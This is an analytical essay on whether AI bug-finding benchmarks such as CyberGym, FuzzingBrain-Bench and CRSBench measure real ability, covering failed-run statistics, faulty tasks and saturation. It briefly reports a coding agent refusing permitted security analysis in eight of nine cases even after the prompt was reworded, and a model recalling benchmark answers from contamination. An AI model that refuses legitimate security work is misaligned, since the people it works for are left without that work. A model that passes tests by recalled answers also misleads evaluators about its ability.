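The estimated total number of vulnerabilities depends heavily on whether the overlap is 25% or 60%. Suppose the overlap is the share of vulnerabilities found by either system that both found. With 45 and 37 finds, a 25% overlap means about 16 shared vulnerabilities and an estimated total of 104, of which 38 remain undiscovered. A 60% overlap means about 31 shared vulnerabilities and an estimated total of 54, with only three undiscovered. Neither total is reliable, since the 60% comes from a different set of vulnerabilities.

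Groß concludes that, by either figure, a substantial share of the vulnerabilities could be found only by fuzzing or only by a language model. A benchmark built only from bugs that Fuzzilli found would therefore leave out many that BigSleep can find. The comparison covers only new code in one unusually well-tested program, so the overlap could differ elsewhere.

### Do benchmark scores predict new finds?

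Wang and colleagues offer the most direct evidence that recall on known bugs carries over to unknown ones. Given a description of each bug, GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.4% of CyberGym's cases, and GPT-5 with high reasoning effort reproduced 22.0% of a random sample of 300. GPT-5 also found more unknown vulnerabilities than GPT-4.1 in the search of 431 projects. Wang and colleagues conclude that CyberGym is a reliable proxy for real-world ability.

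In the open search, GPT-5 found 18 vulnerabilities that GPT-4.1 missed, while GPT-4.1 found only three that GPT-5 missed, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. But with only two models, two unrelated measures would rank them in the same order half the time. The CyberGym scores also come from reproducing bugs that were described to the models, so they are little evidence of whether finding known bugs without a description predicts finding unknown ones.

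Shi and colleagues compared more models, five in all. The models rank in the same order by branches taken with feedback as by confirmed bugs, except for one tie in the branch scores. If the two measures were unrelated, agreement this close would have a 2 in 120 chance of occurring. However, half of the 18 finds came from a single program, QuickJS, and one or two more bugs for Kimi-K2.6 would have changed the order. The comparison also uses branches taken, not recall on known bugs, so it is better evidence for testing one of the skills behind bug finding than for testing recall.

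Good scores do not always carry over, even to a similar task. Wang and colleagues tested three models specialised for software repair, which did well on a repair benchmark but reproduced at most 2.0% of CyberGym's cases. Mythos's low rank for recall in Semgrep's test is another example.

Evidence from everyday use is harder to interpret. Anthropic links the rise in CyberGym scores to an improvement in the reports open-source maintainers receive from language models, which went from mostly worthless to high-quality. That is a change in precision, and better scaffolds or more human checking could also have contributed. The researchers behind the test with 21 logic bugs also looked for new ones and, according to Pogorelec, found previously undisclosed bugs in macOS, the Rust compiler, the security project Caliptra and the part of Linux that checks small programs before the kernel runs them.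 This shows that AI-assisted searches can find new logic bugs, but not that a model with higher recall on the 21 known bugs would find more new ones.

Counts of new bugs also have weaknesses. Maaz and colleagues ran an agent on 100 Python packages and got 984 reports. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 50 of the better-scoring reports and judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be worth reporting. Before they discussed their disagreements, their agreement score was only 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The percentages estimate the agent's precision, but nobody knows how many bugs it missed.

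A better test would score perhaps ten models on known bugs without hints, then give each the same budget to search current versions of similar programs. Reviewers who don't know which model wrote each report would count the new bugs. If the models with the highest recall also found the most new bugs, that would be good evidence that the benchmark ranks them correctly. Researchers could also score each agent separately on bugs found by fuzzers, by other AI systems and by users. Similar rankings on all three would make it less likely that the order depends on how the known bugs were found.

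## What does it show when no tested model finds a bug?

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it can no longer measure improvement. The simplest argument that a benchmark is not saturated is that the best agents still miss some of its known bugs, so a better agent could score higher. Sheng and colleagues make this argument about FuzzingBrain-Bench, concluding that models still have room to improve. Each of the benchmark's 77 targets contains a confirmed bug, but all three Claude models they tested failed to crash the same 13.

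A never-found bug, one that no tested system found in any run, shows room for improvement only if a better model could find it. There are at least five other explanations for why the models missed it, and researchers can check each one.

| Other explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| Nobody can solve the case as set up | Run the reference trigger input through the grader, or see whether an agent finds the bug with a hint |
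| The agents had too few runs | Run the same agents again |
| The budget was too small | Raise it, and look at how the failed runs ended |
| The scaffold was weak | Try another scaffold, or another method such as fuzzing |
| The model refused to do security work | Read the transcripts |

### Can anyone trigger the bug?

Running the reference trigger input through the grader rules out most untriggerable cases. But it proves only that a solution exists, and an agent may have no way of knowing what the grader accepts. Suppose somebody attached the wrong description to a task, so the instructions are to look for a fault in `unpack`, but the grader gives credit only for finding that `pack` loses letters. Every agent that follows the instructions will fail, even though the reference input passes every time.

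Giving agents a correct hint can show whether a bug that no model finds is a valid test case. If an agent finds the bug once it knows which rule the code breaks, the grader works and a model can write the input that triggers the bug. In Anthropic's test with 21 logic bugs, models could find every bug with such hints, so the bugs they missed without a hint were valid.

Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, describes a similar check on a bug in its own code. The bug had crashed a node on Monad's test network because the code relied on an account balance that another transaction could change. In repeated trials, Claude Opus 4.8 did not find the bug when given the code and a design document. The researchers then gave the model a formal specification (a precise mathematical statement of what the function should do) and asked for a proof sketch. The model produced a wrong proof, but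 when they asked it in the same conversation to look for a counterexample, it found the bug.

The last two attempts differed mainly in the instruction, so a bad prompt can also make a bug look too hard for a model. Category Labs warns that its samples are too small for firm conclusions. It also found that a newer model may soon find a bug that an earlier one missed. Claude Opus 4.6 missed a different bug when reviewing a design and found it only while attempting a proof. A few months later, Claude Opus 4.8 found that bug in an ordinary review.

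### How many failed runs are enough?

If one run has a chance p of finding a particular bug, n independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, as in the formula for union recall. After n failures, the highest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one at which this would happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all without success | The chance per run could still be as high as |
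|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For more than about ten runs, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of runs. The agent's chance of finding the bug in a run could be anything from zero up to the limit, so three failures are compatible with a bug that the agent can never find and with one that it would find in more than half of its runs.

Lowering the limit to 5% takes 59 runs on a single bug, which would cost about $1,000 at CRSBench's average of about $17 per run.

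Researchers can say more about a group of bugs than about any one of them. The CRSBench agent missed some bugs in every one of its three runs, and there were nearly four times as many of these as there would have been if all the bugs had been equally hard. Most of them must therefore be harder than average, although nobody can tell which ones.

Sheng and colleagues ran each of their three models once on each target, so each of the 13 uncrashed targets had three failed runs. Because these runs came from different models, the 63% limit applies only to the average of the three models' chances of crashing the target. If the two weaker models had no chance, the strongest could still have a 95% chance, because it tried only once. Adding many runs of weak models would lower the limit on the average but provide almost no information about the best model.

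The limit also doesn't apply to untested models, and a later model may do much better. The models compared on PROBE tended to miss the same bugs, but they were all from roughly the same period.

### Budgets, scaffolds and refusals

When no tested model finds a bug, the result shows only that none found it within the budget allowed. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which fuzzers took a median of 324 days to reveal vulnerabilities in OSS-Fuzz projects, so a fuzzer that finds nothing in eight hours proves little about the bug. FuzzingBrain-Bench allows an agent 100 turns and 30 minutes per target. On the 13 uncrashed targets, Claude Opus 4.8 spent $4.54 and about 15 minutes on average. Sheng and colleagues report that the model tended to use all its turns on the harder targets, so the turn limit probably stopped it more often than the time limit.

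A larger budget doesn't help if the agent stops by itself. Over all 77 targets, Claude Opus 4.8 used a median of 51 turns, although the prompt told it to continue until it was certain no more bugs remained. The other two models had a median of 100. A transcript shows whether an agent stopped early or ran out of turns, but a score doesn't.

The scaffold can matter as much as the budget. depthfirst's *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem* reports a 90% improvement on CyberGym and attributes it to the design of the agent system. The company sells security tools, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But more elaborate scaffolds don't always help. *Will It Mythos?*, on the blog "I've done some things", reports initial runs in which no model did better in full coding agents than in a simple scaffold, a couple did worse, and the full agents consistently cost more.

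Antigravity, Google's coding agent, refused to analyse the code in eight of nine cases, even after he removed words such as "exploitable" from the prompt. He then dropped Antigravity from his rankings and tested Google's models directly. If he had counted the refusals as misses, those eight bugs would have seemed too hard for the model, even though it had not searched for them.

Some refusals are harder to notice. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Claude Fable 5's safeguards passed a prompt to Claude Opus 4.8, the Claude Code scaffold recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. Evaluators who did not search the logs would have attributed Claude Opus 4.8's answers, including its failures, to Claude Fable 5.

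### Thirteen targets that no model crashed

On FuzzingBrain-Bench, Claude Opus 4.8 crashed 60 of the 77 targets, Claude Sonnet 4.6 crashed 50 and Claude Haiku 4.5 crashed 35. The 13 targets that none of the three models crashed come from ten projects, and three of those targets are from the XML library libxml2.

These 13 failures are fairly good evidence of room for improvement. The reference input crashed each target three times out of three, and the benchmark credits any new crash, so no agent can fail by finding the wrong bug. Too few runs or too small a budget could plausibly explain the failures, but there would still be room for improvement, since an agent that needs fewer attempts or less time is better. The failures don't show how much better a model would have to be to succeed.

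They may understate how many known bugs the models missed, since a model may have crashed some of the other 64 targets by triggering a different bug.

The benchmark's scores are harder to interpret than these counts because they also depend on the difficulty factors. The table shows how the three models' results determine each target's factor.

| Difficulty factor | Rule | Targets | Points available |
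|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three models crashed it | 33 | 99 |
| 2 | Two models crashed it, one of them in at least three ways | 9 | 54 |
| 3 | Any other result | 11 | 99 |
| 4 | One model crashed it, in at most two ways | 11 | 132 |
| 5 | No model crashed it | 13 | 195 |

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 196 of 579 points, or 34%. This may overstate the room for improvement, because 195 of the points are for the 13 targets that none of the three models crashed. It earned 51% of the other 384 points.

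The full 579 points may also be impossible to reach. Each uncrashed target offers 15 points for three distinct crashes, but the reference input triggers only one, which is worth five. Based on the crash counts that Sheng and colleagues publish, an agent that matched the best of the three models on every target and also triggered the reference crash in the 13 uncrashed ones would score 313. The other 266 points would require additional crashes, which may not exist.

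The difficulty factors also produce most of the gap between the two best models, Claude Opus 4.8 (196 points) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (156 points). Without the factors, Opus's lead would shrink to 107 crashes against 103, because Sonnet found more crashes in the easy targets and Opus found more in the hard ones. Giving more credit for hard targets is reasonable, but here "hard" means that the other models in the same comparison failed.

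To reduce this circularity, Sheng and colleagues plan to calculate the factors from a wider range of models. They would then compare the resulting scores with an established ranking and adjust the rules until the two agree closely enough. This would introduce another circularity, because a benchmark tuned to match an existing ranking can't provide independent support for that ranking.

The published results include no model from OpenAI or Google and none as recent as Claude Opus 5.5, so an untested model may already be able to find bugs in the 13 targets.

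### Did the combination help, or the extra attempts?

On CRSBench, a fuzzer and an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 both missed the same 54 of the 304 bugs in three runs each. OpenSSF then ran the two together on the hardest bugs, so that each could build on the other's inputs, and reports that the combination found 12 of the 54.

Existing tools could therefore find those 12 bugs, even though both methods had missed them when used separately. Combining the methods may not be why they were found, because the combined system's three runs also gave the agent three more attempts at each bug. If the agent alone had an 8% chance per run of finding each of the 54 bugs, three more runs would find about 12 of them without the fuzzer.

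An 8% chance is realistic. Under one of the two explanations that fit CRSBench's published rates, the agent has a 10% chance per run of finding each bug that is hard for it, so it would find about 15 of the 54. Under the other, it has no chance of finding the bugs it missed, and the result is due entirely to the combination. OpenSSF could settle this by running the agent alone three more times on the same 54 bugs, which would cost about $2,800 at its average price per run. The fuzzer needs the same test, although repeated runs helped it very little in the main comparison.

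After the combined runs, 42 bugs (14% of the set) remained unfound. OpenSSF supplies a reference trigger input for every bug, so most of the 42 are probably solvable. The agent tried each of them six times, three alone and three with the fuzzer, but its average chance of finding one could still be as high as 39% per run. OpenSSF's other bug-finding test uses models such as GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.1 and covers only 51 bugs, so its published results don't show how many of the 42 a newer model would find.

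### Nine bugs that Mythos found

Mythos had already found all nine bugs in *Will It Mythos?*, so at least one model can find them. The benchmark measures how many of them another model finds when told only which file to look at.

GPT-5.5, MiMo and Gemma 4 each detected four of the nine bugs, or 44% (95% interval: 19% to 73%). Each model was supposed to have one run per bug, and a single miss is compatible with a chance of up to 95% that the model detects that bug in a given run.

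The number of attempts can affect whether a model finds a bug. The server running Gemma 4 kept crashing, which gave the model extra attempts, and in one of them it found a hard bug that only Claude Opus had found until then. The author suspects that other models would also do better with a few more tries, and he plans to repeat the test with several attempts per bug.

The budget also distorted the results. GPT-5.5 Pro ranks first with 50% only because its $100 budget ran out after four bugs, two of which it had detected. The results date from May and June 2026, so they don't include Claude Opus 5.5 or the GPT-6 models.

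### When the unsolved tasks are faulty

As agents improve, faulty cases make up a growing share of the ones they fail. Suppose 5 of a benchmark's 100 cases are faulty and impossible to solve. Those 5 are about 6% of the 80 failures when agents solve 20 cases, but half of the 10 failures when agents solve 90. Bugs that no model finds are therefore weaker evidence that agents have room to improve when a benchmark's scores are high than when they are low.

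OpenAI found this pattern in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve 138 of the tasks over 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks.

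In most of the faulty tasks, the tests required something that was not in the description. One task was to write a program that reads Python's type hints. Its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution failed if it gave that function any other name. The reference solution passes such tests, so replaying it could not have exposed the fault. More runs could not have exposed it either, because a solver can also fail 64 times on a task that is merely hard.

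If all 82 tasks were impossible, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, less than three percentage points above the best score at the time. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While solving one of them, the model recalled the release in which the developers had added a parameter that the tests required but the description did not. OpenAI treats this as a sign of contamination. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had risen over the previous six months.

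OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. The best score on it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review with a final human judgement found 27.4% of the 731 tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers found 34.1% broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

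If that estimate is right, a model that solves 80.3% must pass some broken tasks, which can happen because some tests check too little and accept incomplete solutions. Faulty tasks can raise scores as well as limit them, and an audit that examines only the tasks a model failed will miss the ones that raise its score.

These audits concern repairs. A benchmark for finding bugs avoids some of the problems if it accepts any input that triggers the bug. But if it gives agents a description, it can contain the same mismatch. Ding and Wu found 110 such cases in CyberGym.

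### CyberGym's rise from 20% to 97%

When Wang and colleagues released CyberGym in June 2025, the best systems reproduced only about 20% of its bugs from a description. Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 51%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 65% and Claude Opus 4.6 67%, all with one attempt per case. depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* reports 83.1% for Mythos in April 2026. By 8 August the leading score was 93.2%, and on 26 August TrendAI (2026) announced 97% for its system AESIR.

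In 2025, the argument from never-found bugs was correct because the failures mostly showed that agents could improve a lot. Agents made most of that improvement in little more than a year.

The same argument is much weaker for the last 3%. A score of 97% leaves about 45 cases unsolved, fewer than the 110 in which Ding and Wu found a mismatch. depthfirst noticed that some of its failures came from restrictions in the harness, inputs that triggered another bug, or contradictions between the description and the fix. It concludes that CyberGym's standard task is saturated, and that the difference between 90% and 95% may come more from tuning to the benchmark than from better security skills.

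AESIR leads the previous best system by about 57 cases. In Ding and Wu's run of GLM-5.3, CyberGym's grading rule misjudged 109 inputs. Two systems could easily differ by 57 cases because grading errors happened to favor one of them.

The latest score also reflects the work of more than one language model. TrendAI reports that the leading systems use three to seven models in different roles, and that TrendAI solved nearly a third of its cases without any AI. On roughly a quarter of the tasks, fuzzing did better than hours of reasoning by a model. Fuzzers originally found most of CyberGym's bugs, which makes this result less surprising, but it shows that when a model fails on such a bug, another method may succeed quickly.

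Agents can saturate one task without saturating a harder task that uses the same bugs. Most companies publish scores only for the version of CyberGym that includes a description of the bug. The blind version uses the same bugs without the description, and GPT-4.1 solved very few of them in 2025. Current agents would surely do better, but without published scores nobody can say how much room for improvement is left. depthfirst recommends moving to harder tests such as CyberGym-E2E, a set of 920 tasks from the university group that made CyberGym, in which agents must find a bug, trigger it and repair it.

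### Headroom without a ranking

A benchmark can contain many bugs that no model finds and still fail to rank the leading models. A bug that every model misses doesn't affect their order, and neither does a bug that every model finds. On FuzzingBrain-Bench, all three models crashed 33 targets and none crashed 13, so only 31 of the 77 targets distinguish the models by whether they caused a crash. The two best models differ on only 18 targets, of which Claude Opus 4.8 crashed 14 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 crashed the other four. Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 3% of the time.

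Newer models score close together on Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026), a benchmark for finding and repairing security bugs. On 5 November 2026, the top nine entries scored between 74.6% and 80.4%.

| Model | Score | Cost per test |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder | 80.4% | $3.66 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 78.0% | $1.34 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 77.9% | $5.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.5% | $1.25 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 75.4% | $0.05 |

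The best score is about 20 percentage points below the maximum, but Gemini 4 Argon and MiMo V2.6 Flash are only 2.5 points apart, although one costs about 100 times as much per test as the other. The models may be about equally good at these tasks, or most of the tasks may be too easy to separate them and the rest too hard or faulty. Results for each task would help to decide which. If the models all fail on the same tasks, somebody should audit those tasks. If they fail on different ones, at least one model can solve each task, and repeated runs could show which model is more reliable.

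Models with similar benchmark scores can still differ in ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, considers the released version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at developing attacks. Some people had judged the two models about equally good at hacking, which Epoch AI attributes partly to tests that used an early version of Mythos Preview and partly to the fact that many of the benchmarks were close to saturated.

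Conversely, a benchmark can rank today's agents well but leave too little room to show that a new one is better. In the smaller CRSBench test, five agents found between 45% and 92% of 51 bugs, according to OpenSSF, so they are easy to tell apart. But the best, Claude Opus 4.6, missed only four bugs, so a perfect agent would beat it by only four. If two equally good agents differed on four bugs, the same agent would find all four one time in eight by chance. A perfect score would therefore be weak evidence that a new agent is better than Claude Opus 4.6.
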